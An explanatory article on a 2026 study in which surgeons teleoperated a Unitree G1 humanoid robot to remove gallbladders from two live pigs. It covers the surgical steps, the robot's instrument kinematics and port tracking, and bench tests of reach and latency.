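# How surgeons teleoperated humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from live pigs (published July 2026)

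## What was done, and the surgery behind it

In robot-assisted surgery, a surgeon sits at a console, and robotic arms at the operating table repeat the surgeon's hand movements inside the patient. Hospitals use robots built specifically for surgery. In a study published in *Nature* on 8 July 2026, engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego instead used a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to remove the gallbladders of two live, anaesthetised pigs. The G1, which a Chinese company sells commercially, is a general-purpose robot with legs, a head and two arms.

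A surgeon at a console controlled the G1robot's instruments throughout, and the robot performed no step autonomously. Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, report that both operations were completed without conversion, meaning the surgeons never had to abandon the robot and finish by ordinary means. The surgeons set one of its arms aside only to clip the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder, because no clip applier would fit the robot. A person did most of the work of the bedside assistant, who holds the camera and pulls tissue out of the way.

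### The operation, step by step

The operation was a laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder through small cuts, using long instruments and a camera. The gallbladder, a sac up to about 10 cm long on the underside of the liver, stores bile. Surgeons remove it mostly because of gallstones. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, puts the number of these operations in the United States at about 300,000 a year, while *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Abdallah, Sedky and Sedky, 2025) gives a range that goes up to 750,000.

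The surgeon first inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide to make room, then places the ports, or trocars, which are tubes through the abdominal wall for the instruments and camera. Surgeons usually use four ports, as the San Diego team did, with three 5 mm wide and one 12 mm. A grasper then pulls the far end of the gallbladder up towards the patient's right shoulder to bring the underside into view. This is called retraction, and someone has to maintain it while the surgeon works underneath.

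The surgeon now sees the hepatocystic triangle, a small area bordered by the cystic duct (which joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct), the common hepatic duct (which drains the liver), and the edge of the liver. The cystic artery, which supplies the gallbladder with blood, usually crosses this triangle under a layer of fat and fibrous tissue. The surgeon strips that layer away to achieve the "critical view of safety", which has three conditions that must be met before cutting the cystic duct or artery: the triangle is clear, the lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver, and only the cystic duct and cystic artery are visible entering the gallbladder.

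The rule is strict because the main bile duct can look like the cystic duct, and a surgeon who clips and divides the wrong one has cut the duct that drains bile from the liver. According to StatPearls, some injury to the bile ducts occurs in about 0.6% of operations, and in about 0.13% the patient needs reconstructive surgery. Abdallah and colleagues cite studies in which misreading the anatomy was the primary cause of 71 to 97% of injuries. The G1 in San Diego was teleoperated, meaning that a surgeon controlled its movements from a separate console, so the surgeon still had to read the anatomy. Reaching the critical view through the G1 is evidence that the camera picture was good enough and the instruments steady enough for an expert to work with, but not that a robot can tell one duct from another.

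Once the critical view is secure, the surgeon clips the duct and the artery on both sides of where each will be cut, then cuts them. The gallbladder is now attached only to the liver. The surgeon frees it with an electrically heated instrument, working from the neck towards the far end, and checks the liver's raw surface for bleeding. The gallbladder is then removed through one of the ports, usually in a bag.

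### Why this operation, and why pigs

Michael Yip, an engineer and one of the study's senior authors, explained to Oitzman (2026), in *Beyond da Vinci*, why the study used gallbladder removal. The operation is common but calls for fine dissection, for which surgeons want wristed instruments, laparoscopic tools whose tips bend as well as open and close. It is also "what everybody in general surgery gets trained on", so surgeons know well what a good one looks like. The first robot-assisted operation across the Atlantic, which Marescaux and colleagues reported in 2001, was also a gallbladder removal, according to *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model*.

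Surgeons in Chicago and Dundee tried laparoscopic gallbladder removal on animals in the early 1980s, before the first human operation in Lyon in 1987, according to Mannam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) in *Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Versus Open Cholecystectomy in Acute Cholecystitis*. Pigs are now a standard choice because their abdominal organs resemble ours in size and layout. Unlike a training board, a live pig bleeds and breathes, and each breath shifts the ports slightly.

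The resemblance has limits. A pig's gallbladder is largely buried in the liver and sticks to it tightly, so freeing it, the last stage of the operation, carries a higher risk of bleeding and puncture, according to *KeyLoop retractor for global gasless laparoscopy* (Zadey, Leraas and colleagues, 2023). In that paper's trial, five experienced surgeons each operated on three pigs. Four of them, using ordinary hand-held instruments, punctured the gallbladder in every pig. The fifth, who relied more on blunt dissection and less on heat, never did. A bile spill in a pig is therefore weak evidence against the surgeon's instrument.

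The dangerous stage, however, is probably easier in a pig. Zadey and colleagues found the duct and artery longer than in people, with no fat or inflammation around them. *Development and use of a Porcine Liver Model*, written by the teachers of a robotic surgery course, also attributes the ease of the exercise to the long cystic duct. But *Description of the Dunning-Kruger effect in general surgery residents during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a study of how well trainees judge their own skill, describes the two structures as so hard to separate in a pig that the trainees were told to clip both together. The pigs in that study weighed 10 to 15 kg, about half as much as those in the KeyLoop trial, which may explain some of the difference. A healthy pig also has none of the inflammation and scarring that hide the anatomy in people with diseased gallbladders. Most bile duct injuries happen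 when the anatomy is hidden in this way, so success in a pig is weak evidence of how the operation would go in those patients.

For comparison, surgeons in the KeyLoop trial took a median of about seven minutes to remove a pig's gallbladder by hand, and their times fell from one animal to the next as they got used to pig anatomy. Surgeons can therefore be expected to improve somewhat between a first pig and a second with any equipment.

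### The pivot at the port

Operating with long instruments through small holes creates a mechanical problem that affects the whole study. An instrument's shaft can tilt, slide in and out, and turn on its own axis, but the point where it crosses the abdominal wall, called the remote centre of motion, must stay still. If the shaft pushes sideways there, it drags the wall with it, and *Sensorless Remote Center of Motion Misalignment Estimation* (2025) names bruising and tearing as the results.

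The pivot also turns the instrument into a lever. If 15 cm of the shaft is outside the body and 20 cm is inside, moving the outer end 3 cm to the left moves the tip 4 cm to the right. The ratio changes each time the surgeon slides the instrument further in or out. Surgeons spend a good part of their laparoscopic training getting used to this. They keep the pivot in place by watching the tip on a screen, feeling the resistance at the port and correcting as they go.

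The da Vinci, the purpose-built surgical robot made by Intuitive Surgical of California, fixes the pivot mechanically. Each arm can move only in ways that keep one point in space still, and staff line that point up with the port before the operation. A common linkage for this is the double parallelogram, in which sets of bars stay parallel to one another as the arm moves, so the line of the instrument always passes through the same point. The bars keep the pivot in place whatever the software does. *A Unified Benchmark for RCM-Constrained Visual Servoing* (2026) points out that they are also one reason such robots are complicated and expensive.

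Engineers can also leave the pivot to software. An ordinary robot arm has no linkage to hold a fixed point, but a computer can calculate, many times a second, where the arm must move to keep the shaft turning about the port. This is cheaper and more flexible, but *Off-Axis Compliant RCM Joint with Near-Isotropic Stiffness and Minimal Parasitic Error* (2026) notes that the pivot is then only as good as the calibration, sensors and control system. The G1 works this way. Its software had to locate the ports with a camera and calculate the wrist movements from their positions, so any error in a port's estimated position also displaced the pivot.

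The da Vinci is the obvious standard of comparison because it dominates the field. Intuitive (2026) counted 11,710 of its systems installed at the end of June 2026. The San Diego team compared the G1 with two versions of the da Vinci, the commercial Xi and a laboratory system called the da Vinci Research Kit, or dVRK. *Caveats on the first-generation da Vinci Research Kit* (Cui, Cartucho and colleagues, 2022) explains that Intuitive's retired first-generation robots have gone to research institutions under that name. Some laboratories have a complete retired robot and others have a set of spare parts, but according to *Accelerating Surgical Robotics Research* (2021), every kit has the same main components: the arms, the surgeon's console, and controller boxes that give researchers access to the workings. Because the dVRK is old hardware, matching it is a lesser feat than matching an Xi.

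### The question and the people who asked it

Liang and colleagues asked, "can humanoid robots perform surgery safely?" They tested the somewhat narrower question of how close a general-purpose humanoid, holding tools made for human hands, comes to the precision, stability and safety that keyhole surgery demands. Other groups had already used general-purpose arms with software maintaining the pivot, but those arms still carried instruments designed for robots. A humanoid has arms and hands roughly like ours, and most operating rooms were laid out for people, so in principle it could stand at the table and use the instruments already there. The team still had to build a mount to attach each instrument to the G1's wrist, and a small motor to open and close the instrument's jaws.

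Two pigs are too few to show that the robots can be used safely. An operator who injured a bile duct in one operation out of ten would be far too dangerous by the standards of human surgery, but would still have about a four in five chance of completing two operations without an injury. The authors fairly describe their work as a feasibility study.

The paper has ten authors. Six are engineers at the university's Jacobs School of Engineering: Zekai Liang, the first author, Peihan Zhang, Calvin Joyce, Soofiyan Atar, Florian Richter and Yip. Four are from the Department of Surgery: Nikita Thareja, a resident, Garth Jacobsen, Shanglei Liu and Ryan Broderick. Yip, Liu and Broderick conceived the project. The operations took place at the university's Center for the Future of Surgery, a surgical training and research centre where Broderick is interim director. According to the manuscript, one unnamed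 senior surgeon sat at the console for both pigs. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* identifies Liu as the surgeon who teleoperated the robot, but a photograph on the same page shows Broderick controlling a robot from the console during a gallbladder removal.

The team gathered four kinds of evidence. In bench tests, the engineers measured how far the G1 could reach with an instrument, how long it lagged behind the operator's hand and how accurately the instrument's tip followed a set path. In the dry lab, where people practise on training boards without tissue, 18 people moved rubber rings between pegs and 13 people with surgical training did a standard peg-transfer exercise, each with the G1, with a da Vinci or dVRK, and by hand. The team then carried out the two live operations and afterwards surveyed four surgeons and trainees who had set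 up the robot, assisted at the table or sat at the console. The team compared the G1 with other ways of operating only in the dry lab, and did not remove any pig's gallbladder with a da Vinci or by hand. The survey respondents rated only the jobs they had done themselves, so several of the scores each come from one person.

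## How a surgeon's hand movements reached the instruments

The surgeon's hand movements passed through a console, a computer and a robot arm to an instrument made for a person to hold. The surgeon chose where the tip of each instrument should go and which way its jaws should point. The computer worked out where the robot's wrist had to be for the tip to get there, and the arm moved the wrist while the instrument's shaft pivoted about the port. The instrument caused most of the difficulty because it has no motors and its tip bends only when something bends its handle.

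### The console

The surgeon held a Master Tool Manipulator in each hand. This is a small jointed arm ending in a grip for the thumb and finger. Sensors in its joints measure the grip's position and direction, and how far the surgeon has closed it. Although the robot at the operating table was general-purpose, these controls were designed for a surgical robot. They were the kind supplied with the da Vinci Research Kit and would have been familiar to anyone with da Vinci experience.

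*LapSurgie* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the system. Its manipulators, pedals, workstation and display shared a lightweight mobile platform. An earlier G1 system from the same university, described in *Humanoids in Hospitals*, tracked the operator's pose instead.

A foot pedal works as a clutch. The surgeon uses it to disconnect the handles from the instruments, brings both hands back to a comfortable position while the instruments stay still, and then reconnects them, much like lifting a computer mouse that has reached the edge of the desk. The software also scales the surgeon's movements, so a large hand movement can become a small one inside the body. Liang and colleagues do not give the ratio.

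The surgeon watched the operation through a GOOVIS G3 Max, a headset that shows a separate picture to each eye. The pictures came from a stereo laparoscope, a thin camera that records two views from slightly different positions, and the difference between them gave the surgeon a sense of depth. The team used the camera in the robot's head only to locate the ports.

The software defines the target position and direction of the instrument's tip relative to the laparoscope's picture, so when the surgeon's hand moves left, the tip should move left on the screen. If the bedside assistant turns the laparoscope, left on the screen becomes a different direction in the room, and the software needs the camera's new angle to correct for this. Liang and colleagues do not describe how they obtained that angle. Surgeons can adapt to a small mismatch between their hand movements and the movements on the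 screen, but a large one would make the instruments harder to control.

The workstation at the console did the calculations and communicated with the robot over a network using ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), open-source software for passing messages between the parts of a robot. The robot's movements lagged behind the operator's hand movements by about 0.16 seconds.

### The robot

According to Unitree, the G1 is 1.32 m tall and weighs about 35 kg with the battery. The company sells a standard version and the G1 EDU, which differ in ways that matter for surgery.

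| | G1 | G1 EDU |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.32 m | 1.32 m |
| Weight with battery | about 35 kg | about 35 kg or more |
| Joints in the whole robot | 23 | 23 to 43 |
| Joints in each arm | 5 | 5, or 7 with the optional wrist joints |
| Maximum load on an arm | about 2 kg | about 3 kg |
| Customers can write their own control software | no | yes |
| Price before tax and shipping | from $13,500 | on request |

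Liang and colleagues do not say which version of the G1 they used, but it was almost certainly the EDU. Unitree offers software development only on the EDU, and the standard robot's arms lack the wrist joints that the team's method needs. *Humanoids for Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, lists the G1 EDU with seven joints in each arm. The standard robot, advertised at $13,500, therefore could not have done these operations the way the team did them.

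Describing a wrist's position takes three numbers, and describing its orientation takes three more. An arm therefore needs at least six joints to set all six independently. A seventh joint lets the elbow move while the wrist keeps the same position and orientation, which helps the arm avoid obstacles.

*Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deniz, Vega and colleagues, 2026) lists three joints at the G1's shoulder, one at the elbow and three at the wrist. Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025) instead lists three, two and two, presumably because the company counts the joint that twists the forearm as part of the elbow. The two optional wrist joints each turn 92.5 degrees either way.

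Zhang and colleagues simulated how many of the positions and angles needed for a gallbladder removal each of three Unitree robots could reach. The G1, with seven joints per arm, reached 88 to 91% of them, depending on the port. The taller H1, with only four joints per arm, reached at most 11% at any port, however the authors positioned it. They attribute the difference mainly to the number of joints, though the H1's shorter arms, at 34 cm against 45 cm, may also contribute.

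The robot in *Physical AI* (2026) has 29 joints, with six in each leg, three in the waist and seven in each arm. Two optional three-fingered hands, with seven joints each, bring the total to Unitree's maximum of 43.

Unitree says the battery lasts about two hours and the load an arm can carry varies greatly with its posture. It also asks users to keep a safe distance between the robot and people, which is hard in an operating room, where the bedside assistant works within reach of the robot's arms.

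### Is the G1's reach a quarter of a person's?

Liang and colleagues write that the G1 has an "arm span" of about 450 mm, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 m for an adult. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the robot has about a quarter of a person's reach.

The 0.45 m that Unitree calls the G1's "arm span" appears to be the length of one arm. Unitree's wording is probably where the comparison came from. Zhang and colleagues, three of whom led the pig study's engineering work, list 0.45 m as the G1's arm length. American Satellite's *Unitree G1-D Standard A U1 Fixed Base Dual-Arm Wheeled Humanoid Robot*, a reseller's page for a wheeled relative of the G1, also gives 0.45 m as the reach of one arm, without the hand. Arm span is measured from fingertip to fingertip with both arms stretched out sideways. The G1's body is 0.45 m wide when it stands, so an arm span of 0.45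 m would leave no length for the arms.

The G1's comparable arm span is twice its 450 mm arm length plus the distance between its shoulders. The whole robot is 450 mm wide, so its shoulders must be closer together than that, which puts the span between 0.9 and 1.35 m without hands, at least half of an adult's. The G1 is still a small robot with short arms, and its users complained about its reach, but the manuscript's comparison makes the gap look about twice as large as it is, or more.

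### The instrument and its mount

The team used ArtiSential surgical instruments, which LivsMed designed for hand-held use. Liang and colleagues base their calculations on the bipolar fenestrated forceps, a grasper with openings in its jaws. It can also seal small blood vessels by passing an electric current between the jaws. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared the ArtiSential through its 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

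The ArtiSential is a wristed instrument. A mechanical linkage connects a joint at the handle to a matching joint near the jaws, so bending the handle up or to the side bends the jaws too. Robotic instruments have the same freedom of movement, but motors drive them. *LapSurgie* describes hand-held wristed instruments as very difficult to use without extensive training, because the surgeon has to manage the bending tip and the reversed movement about the port at the same time.

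The engineers built a mount that fixes the instrument's handle to the end of the G1's arm, with an identical mount on the other side, so the robot did not grip the instrument with robotic fingers. The software treats the robot's wrist, the mount and the attached part of the handle as one solid piece, which simplifies the calculations because the handle cannot slip. Because of this design, the study did not test whether a humanoid's hands can pick up and work a surgical tool.

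A small motor called a servo opens and closes the instrument's jaws by moving pieces that fit into the handle's finger holes. When the surgeon squeezes the grip at the console, the software converts the squeeze into a jaw angle between 0 and 45 degrees and sends the servo a stream of commands. The range was 0 to 60 degrees in *LapSurgie*, and the team does not explain the reduction.

For the pig operations, Liang and colleagues refer to specialised "robot-compatible wristed instruments", although they describe commercial hand instruments in their methods. Both can be right if "compatible" means that an instrument fits the mount and the servo. But the robot could then use only some of the instruments in an operating room. An instrument with a different handle might need another mount, and one with different internal joints would need new equations for its tip. The calculation that keeps the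 shaft turning about the port would stay the same.

The angle at which the mount holds the instrument also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated gallbladder removal, the G1 reached 70 to 84% of the required positions and angles when a simple rule determined where it stood. Choosing the best place for it to stand raised this to 80 to 88%, and adjusting the mount's angle as well raised it to 88 to 91%. These percentages may not apply to the ArtiSential, because the simulated instruments had motorised tips, while the ArtiSential bends only when the robot turns the handle.

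### Why the handle is hard to control

If the surgeon wants the jaws to point further left while staying in place, motors can turn the jaws of a da Vinci instrument while the shaft stays still. The G1 has to turn the ArtiSential's handle instead, also keeping the shaft still. Because the handle's joints lie some distance from the robot's wrist, the robot must shift its wrist as well as turn it.

The robot holds the handle, not the shaft, and two loose hinges connect the handle to the shaft. The shaft passes through the port, which stops it from flopping about. The positions of the handle and the port together determine the line of the shaft, and so how far each hinge has bent.

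The instrument has no sensors to measure those angles, so the software calculates them from the position of the robot's wrist and the estimated position of the port. An error in the port's estimated position therefore affects both where the software places the tip and the direction it calculates for the jaws.

Bending a stiff hinge also pushes the shaft sideways against the port. A training board holds the port rigidly, but a pig's abdominal wall gives. A surgeon using the instrument by hand pushes on the wall in the same way, but can feel the force and ease off. The G1's control equations use only positions and angles, not measurements of force at the port.

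### From the robot's wrist to the tip

Liang and colleagues model the instrument as three rigid parts: the grip fixed to the robot, a short middle piece, and the long shaft. The grip hinge ("handle 1" in the manuscript) joins the grip to the middle piece, and the shaft hinge ("handle 2") joins the middle piece to the shaft.

The software calculates the position and orientation of the robot's wrist from the angles of its joints. Because the mount is rigid, the software can then work out the position and orientation of the grip hinge. The middle piece has a known length and can swing in only one plane, and the shaft at its far end has to pass through the port. The software uses these constraints to calculate the position of the shaft hinge, and then the two angles by which the handle has bent.

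The position of the tip follows from a single equation. Write *h* for the position of the shaft hinge, *p* for the port and *t* for the tip. Let *l*₀ be the distance from the shaft hinge to the port and *l*₁ the distance from the shaft hinge to the tip. Then:

*t* = *h* + (*l*₁ / *l*₀)(*p* − *h*)

In words: start at the shaft hinge, head straight for the port, and keep going until the whole length of the shaft is used up. The manuscript gives no values for the two lengths, so take *l*₀ = 200 mm and *l*₁ = 350 mm as an illustration. The shaft then has 200 mm outside the port and 150 mm inside. The ratio *l*₁/*l*₀ is 1.75, and the equation becomes:

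*t* = 1.75*p* − 0.75*h*

The minus sign in front of *h* is the reversal familiar from all keyhole surgery. If the shaft hinge moves 10 mm to the right, the tip moves 7.5 mm to the left. The number in front of *p* is how much an error in the port's estimated position is multiplied at the tip. With the shaft hinge fixed, a 3 mm sideways error in the port estimate makes the predicted tip position wrong by 5.25 mm.

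Both effects grow as the instrument goes deeper. In the table, the shaft is always 350 mm long, and only the length inside the body changes.

| Shaft outside the port | Shaft inside the port | Tip movement when the shaft hinge moves 10 mm sideways | Error in the predicted tip from a 3 mm sideways error in the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 mm | 100 mm | 4.0 mm | 4.2 mm |
| 200 mm | 150 mm | 7.5 mm | 5.3 mm |
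| 150 mm | 200 mm | 13.3 mm | 7.0 mm |

Liang and colleagues write in the manuscript that they measured *l*₀ directly from the tool, which suggests a fixed value, but the distance from the shaft hinge to the port changes whenever the instrument slides in or out. If the software kept *l*₀ at 200 mm after the instrument slid in another 20 mm, the equation would place the tip 35 mm short of its true position. The working software therefore presumably updates *l*₀, which it can do because it calculates the shaft hinge's position without using that length. A reader could check this in the program files that Liang made public in December 2025 (*Laparoscopic Humanoid Code*).

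The equation also places the tip on the line of the shaft, even when the jaws have bent away from it, so the position it gives is strictly that of the joint where the jaws begin. If the jaws extended 20 mm beyond that joint and bent by 30 degrees, their ends would be 10 mm to one side of the line. The surgeon would see this offset on the screen and allow for it.

### Which way the jaws point

The team found that the linkage inside the instrument bends the tip by twice the angle of the handle (a ratio of *k* = 2) in both directions of bending. If the robot turns the handle 15 degrees from the line of the shaft, the jaws bend 30 degrees from it. The handle can bend at most about 45 degrees, which would put the jaws at a right angle to the shaft.

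The doubling lets a person reach a wide range of jaw angles without straining a wrist. But it creates a complication for a robot, because the handle's angle changes whenever the shaft tilts, even if the robot does not turn the handle.

To move the tip 40 mm to the left, with the same illustrative lengths, the robot has to move the shaft hinge about 53 mm to the right, which tilts the shaft by about 15 degrees. If the robot shifted the handle without turning it, the handle would now be at 15 degrees to the shaft. The linkage would then bend the jaws 30 degrees relative to the shaft, in the opposite direction to the shaft's tilt. The jaws would end up pointing 15 degrees to the right of their original direction, though the surgeon had asked only for a move to the left.

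To keep the jaws pointing the same way, the robot has to turn the handle by half the shaft's tilt, or about 7.5 degrees. The handle is then 7.5 degrees from the line of the shaft, so the jaws bend back by 15 degrees and cancel the tilt. Surgeons who use these instruments by hand have to learn corrections like this through practice, but at the console the surgeon moves a hand to the left and the software makes the correction.

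### Working backwards from the tip

The calculation so far runs from the robot to the tip, but operating requires the reverse. The surgeon supplies the position and direction of the tip, and the software has to find a position and orientation for the handle that would produce them. It calculates where the tip would be for a possible handle pose, measures how far that is from the surgeon's target, adjusts the pose and tries again.

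The software measures the mismatch as a sum of squares:

mismatch = (*w* × position error)² + (direction error)² + (*v* × excess bend at one hinge)² + (*v* × excess bend at the other)²

The position error is the distance between the calculated tip and the target. The direction error is the angle the jaws would have to turn to match the target. The excess bend at a hinge is the number of degrees it bends beyond 45, or zero if it bends less than that. The numbers *w* and *v* set how heavily position and excess bend count compared with direction. A larger *w* would make the software keep the tip closer to its target position and allow more error in the direction of the jaws. Liang and colleagues do not give the values of *w* and *v*.

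This calculation is called a least-squares search. The team used a standard method for it, the Trust-Region Reflective algorithm, which improves a guess in steps. At each step, it replaces the full equations with a simpler approximation and limits the step to the range where that approximation works well.

The 45-degree limit is "soft", meaning that the search penalizes larger angles but does not forbid them. Suppose the surgeon requests a jaw angle that would require the handle to bend 50 degrees. A hard limit would stop the handle at 45. With a soft limit, the search settles between 45 and 50, closer to 45 if *v* is large, and the jaws fall a little short of the requested angle. The surgeon would notice the instrument respond less and less instead of suddenly stopping. The drawback is that 45 degrees reflects a real mechanical limit in the instrument. If the software commands an angle slightly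 beyond what the handle can reach, the handle will push the shaft against the port.

Once the search has found a pose for the handle, the software adds the mount's fixed offset to get the target for the robot's wrist, and the arm's joints move to reach it. For example, suppose the console scales movements down by three to one, and the surgeon moves a hand 22.5 mm to the left. The target for the tip moves 7.5 mm to the left, so the software moves the shaft hinge 10 mm to the right. This tilts the shaft by about 3 degrees, and the robot turns the handle by about 1.5 degrees to keep the jaws pointing the same way. The ratio and the lengths are invented.

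Accuracy depends on how well the model matches the real instrument. LivsMed does not publish the dimensions of its instruments, so the engineers measured them by hand. If they had measured the shaft as 3 mm too long, the software would place the tip 3 mm deeper in the body than it was. A constant error like this does limited harm while the surgeon can see the tip and steer it by eye. An error that changes during a movement causes more trouble, because the tip follows a different path from the hand.

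### Finding the ports with a camera

The software also needs the position of each port relative to the robot. The team measured this with ArUco markers, square black-and-white patterns similar to simple QR codes. Given a marker's true size, software can calculate its distance and tilt from one image, because a square looks smaller at a distance and distorted at an angle. Before each operation, the team attached boards with these markers at the ports and pointed the robot's head camera at them. Liang and colleagues do not name the camera, but Unitree lists an Intel RealSense depth camera among the G1's sensors.

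The camera measures the marker's position relative to itself. The software uses the camera's known position to convert this into a position relative to the robot's body, then adds the offset from the marker to the port. An error in the marker's measured tilt matters as much as an error in its measured distance. If the port were 50 mm from the marker, a 2-degree error in tilt would shift the estimated port position by almost 2 mm. With the illustrative lengths above, that would cause an error of about 3 mm at the tip.

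In the practice tasks, the markers were on a training board that did not move, so one careful measurement could be used for the whole session. In a live pig, each breath moves the ports. Movement along the line of the shaft causes little trouble, because the shaft slides through the port and the tip stays in place, but sideways movement tilts the shaft. If the shaft hinge stayed still while the port moved 3 mm to the left, the tip would swing just over 5 mm to the left.

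The robot's base also drifted slightly during the operations. Because the software measures the ports' positions from the robot, a drift of 3 mm has the same effect as moving every port by 3 mm. Rotation can cause a larger error. If the robot turned by 1 degree, a port 400 mm from its centre would be about 7 mm from where the software had placed it. The team does not explain how it controlled the legs. *Physical AI* describes a common arrangement for the G1, in which a separate feedback controller controls the legs while other software directs the arms. A robot that balances this way constantly makes small corrections, which could account for some of the drift.

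To cope with these movements, the team used a temporal filter to smooth the estimated positions of the ports over time. This implies that new estimates kept arriving during the operation, although Liang and colleagues describe attaching the marker boards beforehand and do not say whether the boards stayed in view.

Without a filter, one poor image could make the instrument's tip jump while the surgeon was holding still. If the image shifted the estimated port position 3 mm to the right, the software would move the shaft hinge 7 mm to the right to keep the calculated tip on target. But the real port would not have moved, so the real tip would jump more than 5 mm to the left, perhaps while the instrument's jaws were next to the bile duct. If a filter averaged the last ten estimates, the estimated port position would shift by only 0.3 mm and the tip by about half a millimetre.

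Smoothing makes the software slower to respond when a port really does move. A filter that averages over several breaths would keep the estimate near the middle of the port's movement, so the robot would not compensate for each breath and the surgeon would have to do it by eye. A faster filter would follow the breathing more closely but let through more of the errors from poor images. Liang and colleagues do not give the type of filter or its speed, so it is unclear how they balanced responsiveness against these errors. The filter could not correct a large drift, and when one developed, the team stopped operating and recalibrated the robot.

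## Bench tests of reach, delay and accuracy

The engineers tested the G1's reach, delay and accuracy on the bench before anyone operated on a pig. The team's accuracy measure for straight lines leaves out errors that its measure for circles includes, so the two sets of results should be compared with caution.

### Reach

An instrument that pivots about a port sweeps out a cone inside the body whose point is at the port. Liang and colleagues cite design studies in which a cone 60 to 90 degrees wide, reaching 10 to 20 cm from the port, is enough for most keyhole surgery.

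They calculated the G1's cone from a dense grid of possible hand positions. For each position, a solver looked for joint angles that would put the robot's hand there without a collision or a joint passing its limit. They discarded positions with no solution and used the model of the instrument to find the tip position for each of the rest. These tip positions filled a roughly cone-shaped region.

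The team repeated this for different port positions, and both the size and the direction of the cone changed. At a given height, the cone shrank as the port moved closer to the robot's torso. The reversal at the port helps to explain this, because the robot has to bring the handle towards its chest to move the tip away. If 20 cm of the shaft is outside the body, tilting it by 45 degrees brings the handle 14 cm closer. With the port 20 cm from the robot's chest, that would leave 6 cm for the wrist and the mount.

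For comparison, the team modelled the reach of the dVRK, the laboratory version of the da Vinci, as a cone with a rounded base, 100 degrees wide at the point and 20 cm long. The volume of such a shape is

*V* = (2π/3) *r*³ (1 − cos(*α*/2))

where *r* is the length and *α* the angle at the point. This gives 5,985 cubic centimetres. The G1 matched that volume only for some port placements, so the authors conclude that surgeons would have to adapt the standard placements to suit the robot.

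The dVRK is a stricter benchmark than the design studies. By the same formula, a 90-degree cone 20 cm long has a volume of about 4,900 cubic centimetres, and a 60-degree cone of the same length about 2,200. A port placement could therefore fall well short of the dVRK and still allow enough movement for most operations. But volume doesn't show where the cone points, and a large cone is no use if it misses the gallbladder. The calculation also seems to treat each port separately, whereas in an operation the robot has to stand somewhere that suits both arms.

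### Delay

To measure the delay, the team filmed the operator's hand and the robot at 120 frames per second. The robot lagged behind the hand by about 156 ms. The manuscript gives 150 ms as the ideal upper limit for a surgical robot's delay. Each frame lasts 8.3 ms, so the difference of about 6 ms is too small to measure reliably from a single recording.

The control loop on the console's computer takes about 24 ms, including 11 ms for the search that finds the handle's pose. Most of the delay must come from elsewhere, presumably the network and the arm, so speeding up these calculations would save little time.

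Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremControl*, got the delay down to 54 ms on the same model of robot. They blame much of the usual delay on the way humanoids control their joints. The motor pulls each joint towards a target position, as a spring would, while a damping term resists all movement, including the movement the operator wants. For slow movements, the resulting delay is about

2(1 − *η*)/*ω*

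where *ω* is the joint's natural frequency, which rises with the stiffness of the "spring", and *η* is the share of the target's own speed that the controller takes into account, from 0 to 1. If *ω* were 20 radians per second, raising *η* from 0 to 0.7 would cut the delay from 100 ms to 30 ms. In practice, the change saved Xiong and colleagues about 70 ms. The San Diego team does not describe this level of control, but if its G1 used position targets alone, a similar saving may be possible.

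Xiong and colleagues also estimated from published videos that earlier humanoid systems had delays of 178 ms to more than 700 ms. The surgical G1 was quick by comparison, although most of those systems had to copy the movements of an operator's whole body, which is harder.

The 156 ms covers only the path from hand to robot. The surgeon also has to wait for the instrument to move on the screen, and *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures* includes that wait in its definition of delay. Liang and colleagues call their video "low-latency" but give no figure. In *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, a clinical trial of long-distance surgery, encoding and decoding the video took about 20 ms and displaying it about 21 ms. If the San Diego equipment was similar, the surgeon saw the instrument respond after roughly 200 ms.

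The 150 ms mark comes from *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability* (Ichihara and Miura, 2025), in which eight students with no surgical experience stitched a virtual bowel at delays from 0 to 300 ms. Sensors on the scalp recorded activity in a brain region that helps coordinate hand and eye. Among the seven students with usable data, stitching errors rose between 0 and 100 ms. Beyond 150 ms, activity fell in the half of the brain that controls the right hand. At 200 and 300 ms, many participants began to move a little, wait for the picture to catch up and move again, which kept errors from rising further but took longer. Ichihara and Miura conclude that below 150 ms people lose precision without noticing. If they are right, 150 ms is roughly where operators start to compensate, and a robot just under the mark is not clearly safer than one just over it.

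Delay also matters more when the target moves, as it does in a breathing animal. Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, tested 34 people, from medical students to experienced robotic surgeons, using a platform that slid from side to side 12 times a minute. Moving six rings with both hands took about 41 seconds with no added delay, 51 seconds at 100 ms and 59 seconds at 150 ms. The researchers judged delays of up to 100 ms acceptable, but they counted only network and video delay. The robot's mechanical lag, usually under 100 ms, was additional. At the 100 ms limit, the total delay may therefore have been nearly 200 ms, close to the estimate for the G1.

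Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service*, delayed the commands to a simulated robot but not the video, which is closer to what the San Diego team measured. Their 15 engineering students took an average of 22 seconds to move a peg without delay, 27 seconds at 100 ms (a difference that could be due to chance) and 34 seconds at 300 ms. The students had 5 collisions in 267 transfers without delay, and 14 in 90 at 300 ms. Across all conditions, about 70% of collisions happened when one instrument reached for the peg the other was holding. Surgeons bring two instruments close together in a similar way when they dissect around the bile duct.

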